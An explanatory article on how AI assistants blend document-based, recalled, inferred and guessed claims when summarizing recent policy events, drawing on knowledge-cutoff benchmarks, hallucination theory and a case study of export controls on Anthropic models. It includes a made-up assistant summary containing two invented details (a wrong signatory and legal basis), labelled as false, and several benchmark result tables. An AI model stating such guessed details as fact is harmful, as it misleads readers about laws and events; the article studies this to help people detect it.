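# How AI Assistants Can Separate Documented Facts from Guesses When Summarizing Recent Policy Events

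## Attested, recalled, inferred and guessed claims

When AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude summarize new laws, agency orders and court rulings, they typically mix statements they found in a document with others they recalled from training, inferred or made up. The wording does little to help readers tell these apart. The problem is worst for recent events, because training data covers them least.

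An AI assistant runs on a large language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a huge body of writing. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that this writing isn't labeled true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Later training turns the model into an assistant, but it still generates every answer in the same way, whether the statute it describes is real or invented.

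A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers publish more than one version of this date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists February 2025 as Haiku 4.5's "reliable" cutoff, the date up to which its knowledge is fullest and most dependable. Researchers who test a model may find that its knowledge drops off at yet another date.

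Web search lets an assistant summarize events that happened after its training cutoff. In this process, called retrieval, the assistant's software sends a query to a search engine and places the pages it finds in the model's context, the text from which the model predicts its next words. The model can copy from those pages, but it can also still draw on its training, so a sentence it writes with a page in context may not be based on that page.

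People call the resulting errors hallucinations, but they don't all mean the same thing by the word. OpenAI uses it for plausible but false statements. In research on summarization, it covers any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but still counts as a hallucination. Because the word can mean either false or unsupported, it is of little use for sorting claims by their basis.

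### Four kinds of claim

The four categories apply to atomic claims, the smallest statements in a text that a reader can check separately. The sentence "Anthropic suspended the models in June and restored them in July" contains two atomic claims.

Suppose an assistant is summarizing an agency's press release, dated January 2, about a proposed rule. The release gives March 3 as the deadline for comments, and the summary repeats the date. This is an attested claim, one stated in a source that the assistant has in front of it and can point to. The summary adds that the agency belongs to the Commerce Department, which the release does not mention. This is a recalled claim, one that the model reproduces from training with no source in hand. The summary also says that the public has 60 days to comment. The release does not state that figure, but it follows from the two dates, so it is an inferred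 claim, derived from attested or recalled claims by reasoning that the assistant could set out. Finally, the summary says that the rule applies only to companies with more than 500 employees. This is a guessed claim, a specific and plausible detail based only on what such texts usually say.

The assistant could also have left the threshold out. Abstention means declining to answer, or omitting a claim, because the basis for it is too weak. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

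A recalled claim states a fact that was in the training data, while filler only follows a pattern found there. The two look the same to a reader, who sees no source for either and has no access to the training data.

Even attested and recalled claims can be hard to tell apart from a model's answer alone. A model asked for the capital of France will answer "Paris" whether the document in its context is about Paris or about melting snow. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user asks where such an answer came from. They gave four open models, of 7 to 32 billion parameters, simple factual questions with one-sentence documents. After each answer, they removed or replaced the document in the model's cache (the stored results of its earlier computation) before asking about the source. None of the models' reports about the source changed.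 Next they copied in the cached question and answer from a run with the same wording but a different document, and every report switched to match that run.

The model's report of its source therefore depends on a trace left while it was answering, and rereading the document plays no visible part. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to label its claims, since some record of the source exists inside the model. However, the trace may show only that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it. The researchers also kept only runs in which the first report was as expected, so their results don't show how often such reports are accurate. The results come from short answers about capitals and chemical symbols, and may not apply to a paragraph on export law.

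### One event, sorted

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a single model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted organizations. Three days later the US government applied export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad or release to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, as Kahn reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). A set of US organizations regained Mythos 5 after June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned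 on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives these dates, and Bove (2026) confirmed the return for Fortune in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The following summary is a made-up example, written as if by an assistant that has only *Redeploying Fable 5* open. Two of the summary's statements are false.

> On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the Export Administration Regulations, acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler signed the directive, which relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, nineteen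 days after the suspension.

How finely to divide such a text into claims is a design decision, as Liu and colleagues say of claim extraction in general. They also warn against treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim, so any hedge has to stay with the claim it weakens. The imagined summary contains no hedges and yields eleven claims.

| Atomic claim | Kind | Result of the check |
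|---|---|---|
| The government applied export controls to both models on June 12 | Attested | Correct |
| Anthropic suspended both models for all users | Attested | Correct |
| The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations | Recalled | Correct |
| The bureau issued the directive | Inferred from the bureau's role | Correct in substance; the Commerce Secretary signed |
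| Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Attested | Correct, though Anthropic considers the finding minor |
| That finding was the reason for the directive | Inferred from the order of events | Plausible; accounts differ |
| Jeffrey Kessler signed the directive | Filler | False |
| The directive rested on the AI Diffusion Rule | Filler | False |
| The government lifted the controls on June 30 | Attested | Correct |
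| Anthropic restored access on July 1 | Attested | Correct |
| Nineteen days passed between suspension and return | Inferred by subtraction | Correct |

The second sentence of the summary alone holds a recalled claim, an attested one and two inferences, all in the same tone.

Anthropic wrote that the directive "came after" the government learned of the Amazon report, and the summary inferred that the government acted because of the report. This inference is reasonable. Kahn reported Anthropic's account that officials had told the company they acted after learning of a bypass, and Anthropic's June 12 statement introduced the same explanation with the words "Our understanding is". But two news agencies that saw the government's letter described it differently. Reuters, in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that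 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted because officials feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg, in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions and only cited laws on that subject. Some observers said the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Kessler, questioned in the House in July, attributed the decision to "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reported. Because these accounts differ, a summary should present any motive only as an inference and say who made it.

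Anthropic's post doesn't give the letter's signatory or legal basis, though a reader would expect both. Lutnick signed the letter, according to the law firm note Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), although Kessler would be a natural guess because he is the under secretary in charge of the bureau. The letter cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations and a 2018 statute on emerging technologies. Commerce had rescinded the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, but the rule would also have been a tempting guess for the legal basis because it covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

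If the summary had named Lutnick, it would have been right, but the name would still have been a guess, because nothing in the assistant's sources or memory supported it. A similar guess about the June 30 letter would have been wrong. Lutnick addressed the June 12 letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so anyone guessing would name Amodei again. The June 30 letter went to Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

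### Source and likelihood

Attested claims are sometimes false and inferred ones sometimes reliable, and the documents on this event include examples of both. On June 18 four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about the directive. The body of their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), cites "14 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)". Their first question correctly cites the same section under title 15; title 14 covers aviation and space. An assistant that repeats the citation from the body of the letter makes an attested claim, based on an official document, that cites the wrong title.

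Mayer Brown's lawyers placed Lutnick's letter of June 26 "one week" after his letter of June 12. The dates are two weeks apart, so the inferred claim is almost certain and the attested one is mistaken. Sources also differ on the length of the whole episode. Bove wrote two weeks, while Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, wrote about three. Going by the dates, the controls ended after 18 days and Fable 5 came back after 19.

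Some attested claims have no evidence to support them. The website Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported as fact that Fable 5 had returned around June 18 or 19, then withdrew the report because it could not substantiate the claim. An assistant that searched before the correction would have found the false claim of a return as well attested as the suspension.

Each claim can therefore be placed on two scales, source and likelihood, which require different checks. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a proposal to separate these checks entirely, because comparing a claim with the evidence the model was supposed to use requires only that evidence, while comparing it with the world requires an outside authority. Liu and colleagues add that someone must also decide which standard takes priority when the two disagree, a choice they call the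 conflict policy. "One week" is faithful if the task is to summarize Mayer Brown's note, but it is an error if the task is to tell a reader what happened, which is presumably what most people who ask about a policy event want to know.

Recognizing the more reliable source does not ensure that an AI system will give much weight to that source's record. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports experiments in which systems that were similarly good at identifying the more reliable source differed widely in how much a source's record affected their final choice.

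### Why policy events are hard

A policy summary consists largely of names, dates, thresholds, section numbers and legal status. OpenAI compares such facts to a pet's birthday, because no pattern in the data predicts them and a model that hasn't learned one can only guess. Even an informed guess can be wrong when the policy is new. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, and Harvard Law Review called it odd that Commerce cited the section for an order covering foreign nationals everywhere. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for it. A model guessing which provision Commerce had cited would probably have ranked this one low. The government had sent the order as a private letter to one company, and reporters didn't obtain copies for the first few days, so no public source could have supplied the answer during that time and the only sound course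 was to leave the provision unnamed.

Facts also go out of date, and a sentence about Fable 5 that was correct on June 20 was wrong by July 2. Fable 5's training data ended in January 2026, so the model had no record of its suspension. Anthropic lists a cutoff of June 2026 for its current models, including Fable 5.2, so their training data may include the suspension but not the return. Willison (2026) recorded that Anthropic added a notice about the episode to the standing instructions for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.

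Official prose is also easy to imitate, and many readers can miss invented details in the right format. South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on March 25, 2026, and the Government Gazette published it on April 10. The Next Web reported that the news outlet News24 then checked the bibliography and found that at least six of the 67 academic citations were to nonexistent articles in real journals. The government withdrew the draft in late April. The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, presented his explanation as an inference. In the statement that iAfrica quoted, he said "the most plausible explanation" was that AI-generated citations had gone in without proper verification.

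## What a model knows about events near its cutoff

A declared cutoff is a single month, but a model usually knows less about events in the months leading up to it. On June 12, 2025, Vietnam's National Assembly adopted a reform that reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34 and abolished the districts below them, effective July 1. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the new map. The four oldest Claude models in the test (Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) gave the new province for at most 5% of places in merged provinces, even when the question mentioned the reform, although Anthropic says their training data runs to July or August 2025. Opus 4.7, whose data runs to January 2026, did know about the reform.

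### Why knowledge thins out early

People keep writing about an event long after it happens. A new regulation first appears in a press release and a few news reports, and law firm notes, court opinions, encyclopedia articles and passing mentions follow over months and years. If a model's training data ends a few weeks after the event, it contains only the earliest of this writing, alongside years of text about the previous rule. Models tend to learn a fact better when it appears many times in their training data.

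Old copies of web pages add to the imbalance. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed this with open models whose training data they could search. They proposed the term "effective cutoff" and defined it for one resource at a time: for Wikipedia, it is the date of the version that best matches the model. To find it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

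perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and familiar text scores lower. The researchers averaged the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme 2.5% at either end, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

For models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, the method gave an effective cutoff of March 2020. That was the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile, which the collection's makers had deliberately included three times. RedPajama, a later model, had a 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but its perplexity was lowest for versions from mid-2019. The cause was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used heavily in training. A 2023 crawl still contains many pages with Wikipedia text dating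 back to 2016, and over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data predated 2023. Developers try to remove duplicates, but they miss near-copies that differ only in spacing or footnote numbers. Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. Deduplicating the Pile removed the extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia, and a model trained on the result had an earlier effective cutoff.

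These models are several years old, and the leading labs don't publish their training data, so outside researchers can't repeat the search on current models. But other sites copy statutes and agency guidance, just as they copy Wikipedia articles, and leave the copies up after the law changes. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a taxpayer who relies on a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 when the tax code it learned dates from 2022.

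Developers also train models in stages, and later stages can add newer text. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) detected this from verb tenses in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there", which a model should continue with "was", and compared the probabilities of the next word. They defined a model's implied current year as the first year for which present and future verbs ("is", "are", "will") together become more probable than past ones. OLMo2, an open model, trained first on a large general collection of web text and then on a smaller, selected one. Between the two stages, its implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version of the model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one.

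Across 13 models, the year implied by verb tenses differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, while the perplexity method was off by 2.71 years. This result is compatible with the claim in *Dated Data* that the version of Wikipedia a model knows best can be much older than its newest training text. For example, a model whose verb tenses imply 2023 might still know the 2019 version of Wikipedia best.

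### Measuring the drop with news questions

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity, so researchers measure these models' cutoffs by asking them questions. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) draws its questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. A language model drafted some 8,400 questions, and the researchers kept 1,713, about seven per week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out. They dropped questions about scheduled events, such as the date of a holiday, because a model can answer those without having seen any news.

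Each model answered every question with instructions not to speculate and to write "I don't know" when it didn't know. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for faithfulness to a reference answer, where 2 means full agreement. Its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

To locate the drop, the researchers put the scores in date order and ran PELT, a changepoint algorithm. It divides the series into segments with different averages, minimizing the spread of scores within segments plus a penalty for each break. A break is kept only if it reduces the spread by more than the penalty, so the algorithm can find several breaks or none.

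| Model | Declared cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured breaks | Average score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 before the breaks | 6.5% before, 77.0% after |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, then 0.93, then 0.05 | 28.7%, then 46.8%, then 95.1% |
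| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 0.72, then 0.19 | 5.9%, then 32.2% |

Asking a model for its cutoff is a poor way to find out. Grok-4's measured and declared cutoffs agree, but its answer was a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was almost three years earlier than its declared cutoff, and its scores fell ten months before the declared cutoff.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 first trained on data up to early 2023 and then on a sparser selection of newer text. A refusal presumably scores zero, so dividing the model's average score by the share of questions it attempted gives a rough score for the attempts alone. That score is 1.75 both before February 2023 and in the period after it. The model's answers were about as good as before, and its average score fell because it declined more questions. Sparse data could explain the extra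 refusals, but so could training that taught the model to decline questions about recent events.

GPT-OSS-120B is more worrying for anyone who wants a summary of a recent law, because it still attempted about two-thirds of the questions about events after September 2023, and those attempts scored only 0.28 out of 2 by the same calculation. Small models may be especially prone to attempting questions they can't answer well. After their last measured break, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 refused 46.1% of questions, while the 4-billion-parameter version refused 12.6%.

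The scores contain some noise, because a model that guesses the winner of a tennis match has an even chance of being right, and the scoring model is sometimes lenient. The researchers give the example of a question about the date of George Foreman's death in March 2025. A model might reply that Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", which could earn a high score because it was reasonable given older data. Policy summaries can contain the same mistake when a status changes after the cutoff.

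All three models in the table date from 2025. Pęzik and colleagues have since added newer models to their online leaderboard, with an average score for each month of news:

| Month of the event | GPT-5 (declared September 2024) | Gemini 3 Pro (declared January 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (declared August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1.86 | 1.89 | 1.29 |
| July 2024 | 0.91 | 1.69 | 1.49 |
| September 2024 | 0.51 | 1.83 | 1.40 |
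| November 2024 | 0.29 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| January 2025 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.09 |
| March 2025 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| May 2025 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Each monthly figure is based on only about 30 questions, but the differences are large. GPT-5's score had halved by two months before its declared cutoff, and Claude Opus 4.5's was close to zero five months before its own. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell much more abruptly, from 1.57 to 0.14 in two months.

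Some declared cutoff dates match test results. *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of financial events month by month, puts Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff at February 2025, the same month Anthropic lists as the model's "reliable" cutoff. The estimate for the newer Haiku 5.5 also matches its declared month, June 2026. For other models, the decline in knowledge was hard to date, and some showed no detectable decline in the period covered. When a developer publishes both a reliable cutoff and an end date for the training data, the reliable cutoff is the better guide for a question about a recent law.

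Giving a model newer text may not fully make up for a lack of training on recent events. *Are LLMs Prescient?* tested models on questions drawn from each day's news. Between 2020 and 2024, their accuracy fell by about 22% on true-or-false questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones. It fell even when the prompt included an article containing the exact answer. Those models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

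### The life of a rule

Having few documents is especially risky for policy because a rule changes status several times, and most documents about it describe a stage that hasn't happened yet. The table follows an imaginary rule that requires data centers to report their electricity use. The last column shows the answer a user might get in December 2026 from a model whose training data ended at that stage.

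| Stage | What happens | What the model might report |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed, March 2025 | The agency invites comments on a draft | Data centers must report their electricity use |
| Adopted, September 2025 | The agency approves the final text | The reporting duty has begun |
| Published, October 2025 | The official journal prints the text, with a start date of January 5, 2026 | The rule took effect on January 5, 2026 |
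| Delayed, December 2025 | The agency moves the start to July 6, 2026 | The rule took effect on July 6, 2026 |
| In force, July 2026 | The duty to report begins | All data centers must report |
| Amended, August 2026 | The agency exempts small sites | Large data centers must report |
| Repealed, October 2026 | The agency withdraws the rule | The rule no longer applies |

Suppose the training data ends in November 2025 and includes many statements that the rule "will take effect on January 5, 2026". The assistant's software supplies the current date, December 5, 2026. Because January 5 has passed, the model writes that the rule took effect then. This claim reads like a recalled fact, but the model inferred it from the schedule alone. It would have been correct to write, "The agency had scheduled the rule to take effect on January 5, 2026." A model whose data ended just after the delay would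 give the right start date, July 6, but it would still be inferring that the rule had started on time.

In July 2025, Myanmar's military government announced an election for that December. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) includes the announcement among its test cases, with a passage in which the government "plans to hold a general election" on a December date still to be set. A model that has seen only this kind of text can report the plan, but it has no basis for saying that the vote took place or who won.

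A model can describe a recent policy but omit its repeal. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, lasted from January to May 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1.09 on news from that January and 0.14 on news from May, so without search, its answers are much more likely to include the rule than its repeal.

Giving a model today's date doesn't reliably make it use the right verb tenses. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small OLMo2 model to use a line in its instructions stating the current year. When asked for the year, the model gave the stated one in 94.6% of 351 trials, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7%. In a wider test of recent open models, the best result for verb tense was 53.3%, from a model that gave the correct year every time. So a model might correctly give the date as December 2026 and still write that a rule "will" take effect in January 2026. These results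 come from single next-word predictions by fairly small models, and a large assistant writing a full summary may do better.

Even a model trained on reports of the final stage may not use that information. In Vietnam, a committee of the National Assembly approved the new communes in principle on June 5, 2025, the Assembly adopted the new provinces on June 12, and the committee formally approved the communes on June 16. The new provinces and communes took effect on July 1. Phan and Nguyen note that a model whose training data ends during those weeks may have learned the headline without the details. Current models show a similar gap. Claude Opus 5.5 named the successor of all 29 old provinces that had merged into a province with a different name, but it named the correct new commune only 65% of the time. GPT-6 also got every province right, but only 40% of the communes.

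Of the 67 models, 20 knew about the reform when the question mentioned it. When it didn't, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of old addresses, and most simply gave the old one. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month brought several of them to 100%. The position of the date also mattered. When the researchers put today's date in the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before the user's question) and turned reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in at least 68% of their answers. Some of these answers may be fair readings of the question, since someone who types an old address could be asking about the old map. But some models, including DeepSeek's, often gave the old province even for communes under their new names.

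The reform changed in 2026, when three provinces became centrally run cities and 22 rural communes became urban wards. As a result, four of the 7,995 reference answers in *ViAdminShift* are correct only for July 1, 2025.

Users rarely put a date in their questions, and many don't know that a rule has changed. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed any intervention. The model answered from US workplace standards that the researchers call outdated, which set higher, less protective thresholds. It didn't mention that 15 micrograms is the limit in EU rules that the researchers date to February 2024, or that its information might be old. Their tests put the model's effective cutoff in the fall of 2023, so its training data probably didn't include the new limit. An EU limit doesn't bind an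 American employer, but the question didn't say where the factory was. Even without information about the EU rule, the model could have specified which country's standards it was using and how recent its information about them was.

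## Why a model fills gaps with plausible detail

When a model's training data contains little about a new rule, the model often supplies a specific date, name or section number instead of leaving such details out. Pretraining encourages this by teaching the model to produce text that resembles its training data. Writing about regulations is full of start dates and officials' names, so the model learns to include them, even for rules that the data never mentions.

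### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, calculated how often a calibrated language model must be wrong about arbitrary facts, which it can learn only from text that states them. One of their examples is what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. The date a regulation takes effect is also mostly arbitrary. Arithmetic is different, because a model that has learned the rules can compare two numbers that no document has compared.

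Suppose a training set contains one million statements, each giving the start date of a rule. Well-known rules account for 750,000 of them, and each of the other 250,000 concerns a rule that appears nowhere else in the set. A statement removed at random would have a 25% chance of being the only one about its rule, so a new statement has about a 25% chance of concerning a rule the set lacks. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the facts that appear once to estimate how much new text will be about facts that don't appear.

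Kalai and Vempala then assume that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. Since a quarter of new statements concern rules outside the training set, a calibrated model must produce unfamiliar statements about a quarter of the time. Almost all of these will be false, because each rule has one right start date and hundreds of wrong ones, and the training set has no information about which is right.

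The simplest version of their result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. The bound can't be much stronger, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model with an error rate no higher than M. It repeats memorized facts most of the time and otherwise picks unseen statements at random.

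Kalai and Vempala deliberately chose an easy setting. Every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, the world never changes, and the model writes without a prompt. All unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They expect more errors when a prompt differs from the training data, but concede that some features of real text, such as documents that contain several facts, might make errors rarer.

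The third term is tiny for facts such as what someone ate for lunch, because the possible falsehoods are almost endless. But if the only possible falsehoods are the 364 wrong start dates for each rule, the term is 0.82, and the bound isn't useful for start dates. A later version of the argument works better for them.

### From judging statements to writing them

In 2025 Kalai and Vempala, with two colleagues, published that version in OpenAI's paper on hallucination. It compares writing with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements to judge come from the training text, which again contains no errors, and half are random picks from the set of plausible errors. The model acts as the judge. It accepts a statement as valid if its own probability of generating that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

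error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and in real text.

A model can misjudge a statement in two ways. If it accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The model can also reject true statements. Suppose these make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. If δ is near zero, about 20% of the model's own output also falls below the threshold. At most |V| true statements fall there, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. That is a very small share, so nearly all of the 20% must be false.

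Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training pushes the model toward that correction.

This result links a model's writing errors to how learnable the subject is. A good model rarely misspells a word because spelling follows patterns that let it distinguish correct spellings from incorrect ones. The same model will write many wrong start dates, since these follow too few patterns for it to identify the right one.

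For arbitrary facts, the OpenAI paper derives a bound that covers questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N. The proof assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and only one way to write it.

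In the imagined set of a million start dates, s is 0.25 and |E| is 364. For a model with δ = 0, the bound is

0.250 − 0.005 − 0.118 = 0.127,

so the model would give a false date at least 12.7% of the time. Most of the difference from 25% is a margin for chance, which shrinks as the training set grows. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, the bound would be 23%. With only 1,000 examples, the margin would be larger than 1 and the bound would be useless.

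The model may well recall the dates of the 250,000 rules that appear once. Its errors mainly concern rules that don't appear at all, and the number of rules that appear once only helps estimate how often these absent rules come up.

Real start dates are also easier to guess than those in the proof, because lawmakers and agencies favor certain days. Suppose 30% of rules start on January 1, 20% on July 1, and the rest are spread over the year. A model that guessed dates in these proportions would be right about an unfamiliar rule about 13% of the time (0.3² + 0.2²), compared with 0.3% if all days were equally common. Its mistakes would be harder to notice, though, because half its guesses would be January 1 or July 1.

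### What this predicts for policy

The argument applies to some parts of a policy summary much better than to others:

| Detail | What the training text offers | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The department that an old agency belongs to | Many mentions | Few errors |
| The start date of a major rule from years ago | Many mentions | Few errors |
| A vote recorded only in a town council's minutes | One mention or none | Frequent errors |
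| The signatory of an order issued after the cutoff | No mentions | An error, unless the guess is lucky |
| The number of days between two known dates | Learnable arithmetic | No statistical reason for errors |
| The start date of a rule postponed after the cutoff | Many mentions of the old date | The old date, for a reason outside the argument |

In the last case, the model recalls something that used to be correct. Kalai and Vempala treat outdated training data as a separate cause of errors, and they assume for their bound that none of the data is outdated.

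Models have often invented academic references, which is harder to explain. Authors, libraries and search indexes all list published articles, so few articles should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala make an exception for very recent publications, such as those from the last day, which others have not yet had time to cite. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

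A major regulation resembles a published article, because the agency, law firms and reporters all repeat its main details. The bound therefore gives little reason to expect a false start date for a famous statute, and when a model gives one, a better explanation is that it stored the date poorly. Local decisions are more like the obituaries and town meeting notes that Kalai and colleagues mention as likely sources of facts that appear only once. A new national rule also starts with few mentions, but gains more as coverage builds up.

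The singleton rate underestimates how often a model will be wrong about events after its cutoff. The proof assumes that users' questions have the same mix of subjects as the training data, but people ask about this month's rules far more often than the training data mentions them. If half of all questions were about such rules, a model without search could answer that half only by guessing, however low its singleton rate.

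### Abstaining, and having the document

According to the OpenAI paper, errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Its example of an error-free system answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system isn't calibrated in the sense used in the proof, because its output looks nothing like ordinary text. Later training can also move a model away from calibration. On a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers.

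Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not solve the problem, because the bound on errors already accounts for such examples. A model that imitates this text will say "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears there, but not necessarily in response to the questions it can't answer. OpenAI's paper also attributes the errors that remain after later training to tests that reward guessing.

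Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that a model can't avoid errors just by giving up calibration if it still produces statements absent from its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, any such model has a nonzero error rate with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the maximum number of facts and |U| is the number of unseen statements. The model might spread its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them false, or concentrate it on a few with no basis for choosing the true ones. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements.

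They also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of output that was new closely tracked the share that judges rejected. However, the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the experiment is weak evidence about false dates or names. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce errors while still letting it produce new text.

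An assistant that could only repeat its training data couldn't describe a new policy event. If it has the agency's notice in its context, it no longer has to guess which unseen statements are true. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to add unsupported claims when it has a source document, because it could check its draft against the document and remove them. Unsupported details in a summary of a supplied press release therefore need another explanation.

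### Familiar names and unfamiliar news

The way a model determines whether to answer may partly explain why it fills gaps with plausible detail. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the computations inside Claude and found that it declined to answer by default. When the model recognized a person or thing, an internal feature turned this default off. The researchers proposed that many hallucinations happen when the default turns off by mistake.

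Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in smaller open models, mainly the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

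They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many components, only a few of them active at once. For each component, they compared how often it was active at the end of known and unknown names. The components that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers, and some worked for all four kinds of entity. One became active for "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", but not for Michael Jordan or "12 Angry Men". On 283 song titles released after the models' cutoff, the "unknown" components were more active and the "known" ones less active, as the researchers had expected.

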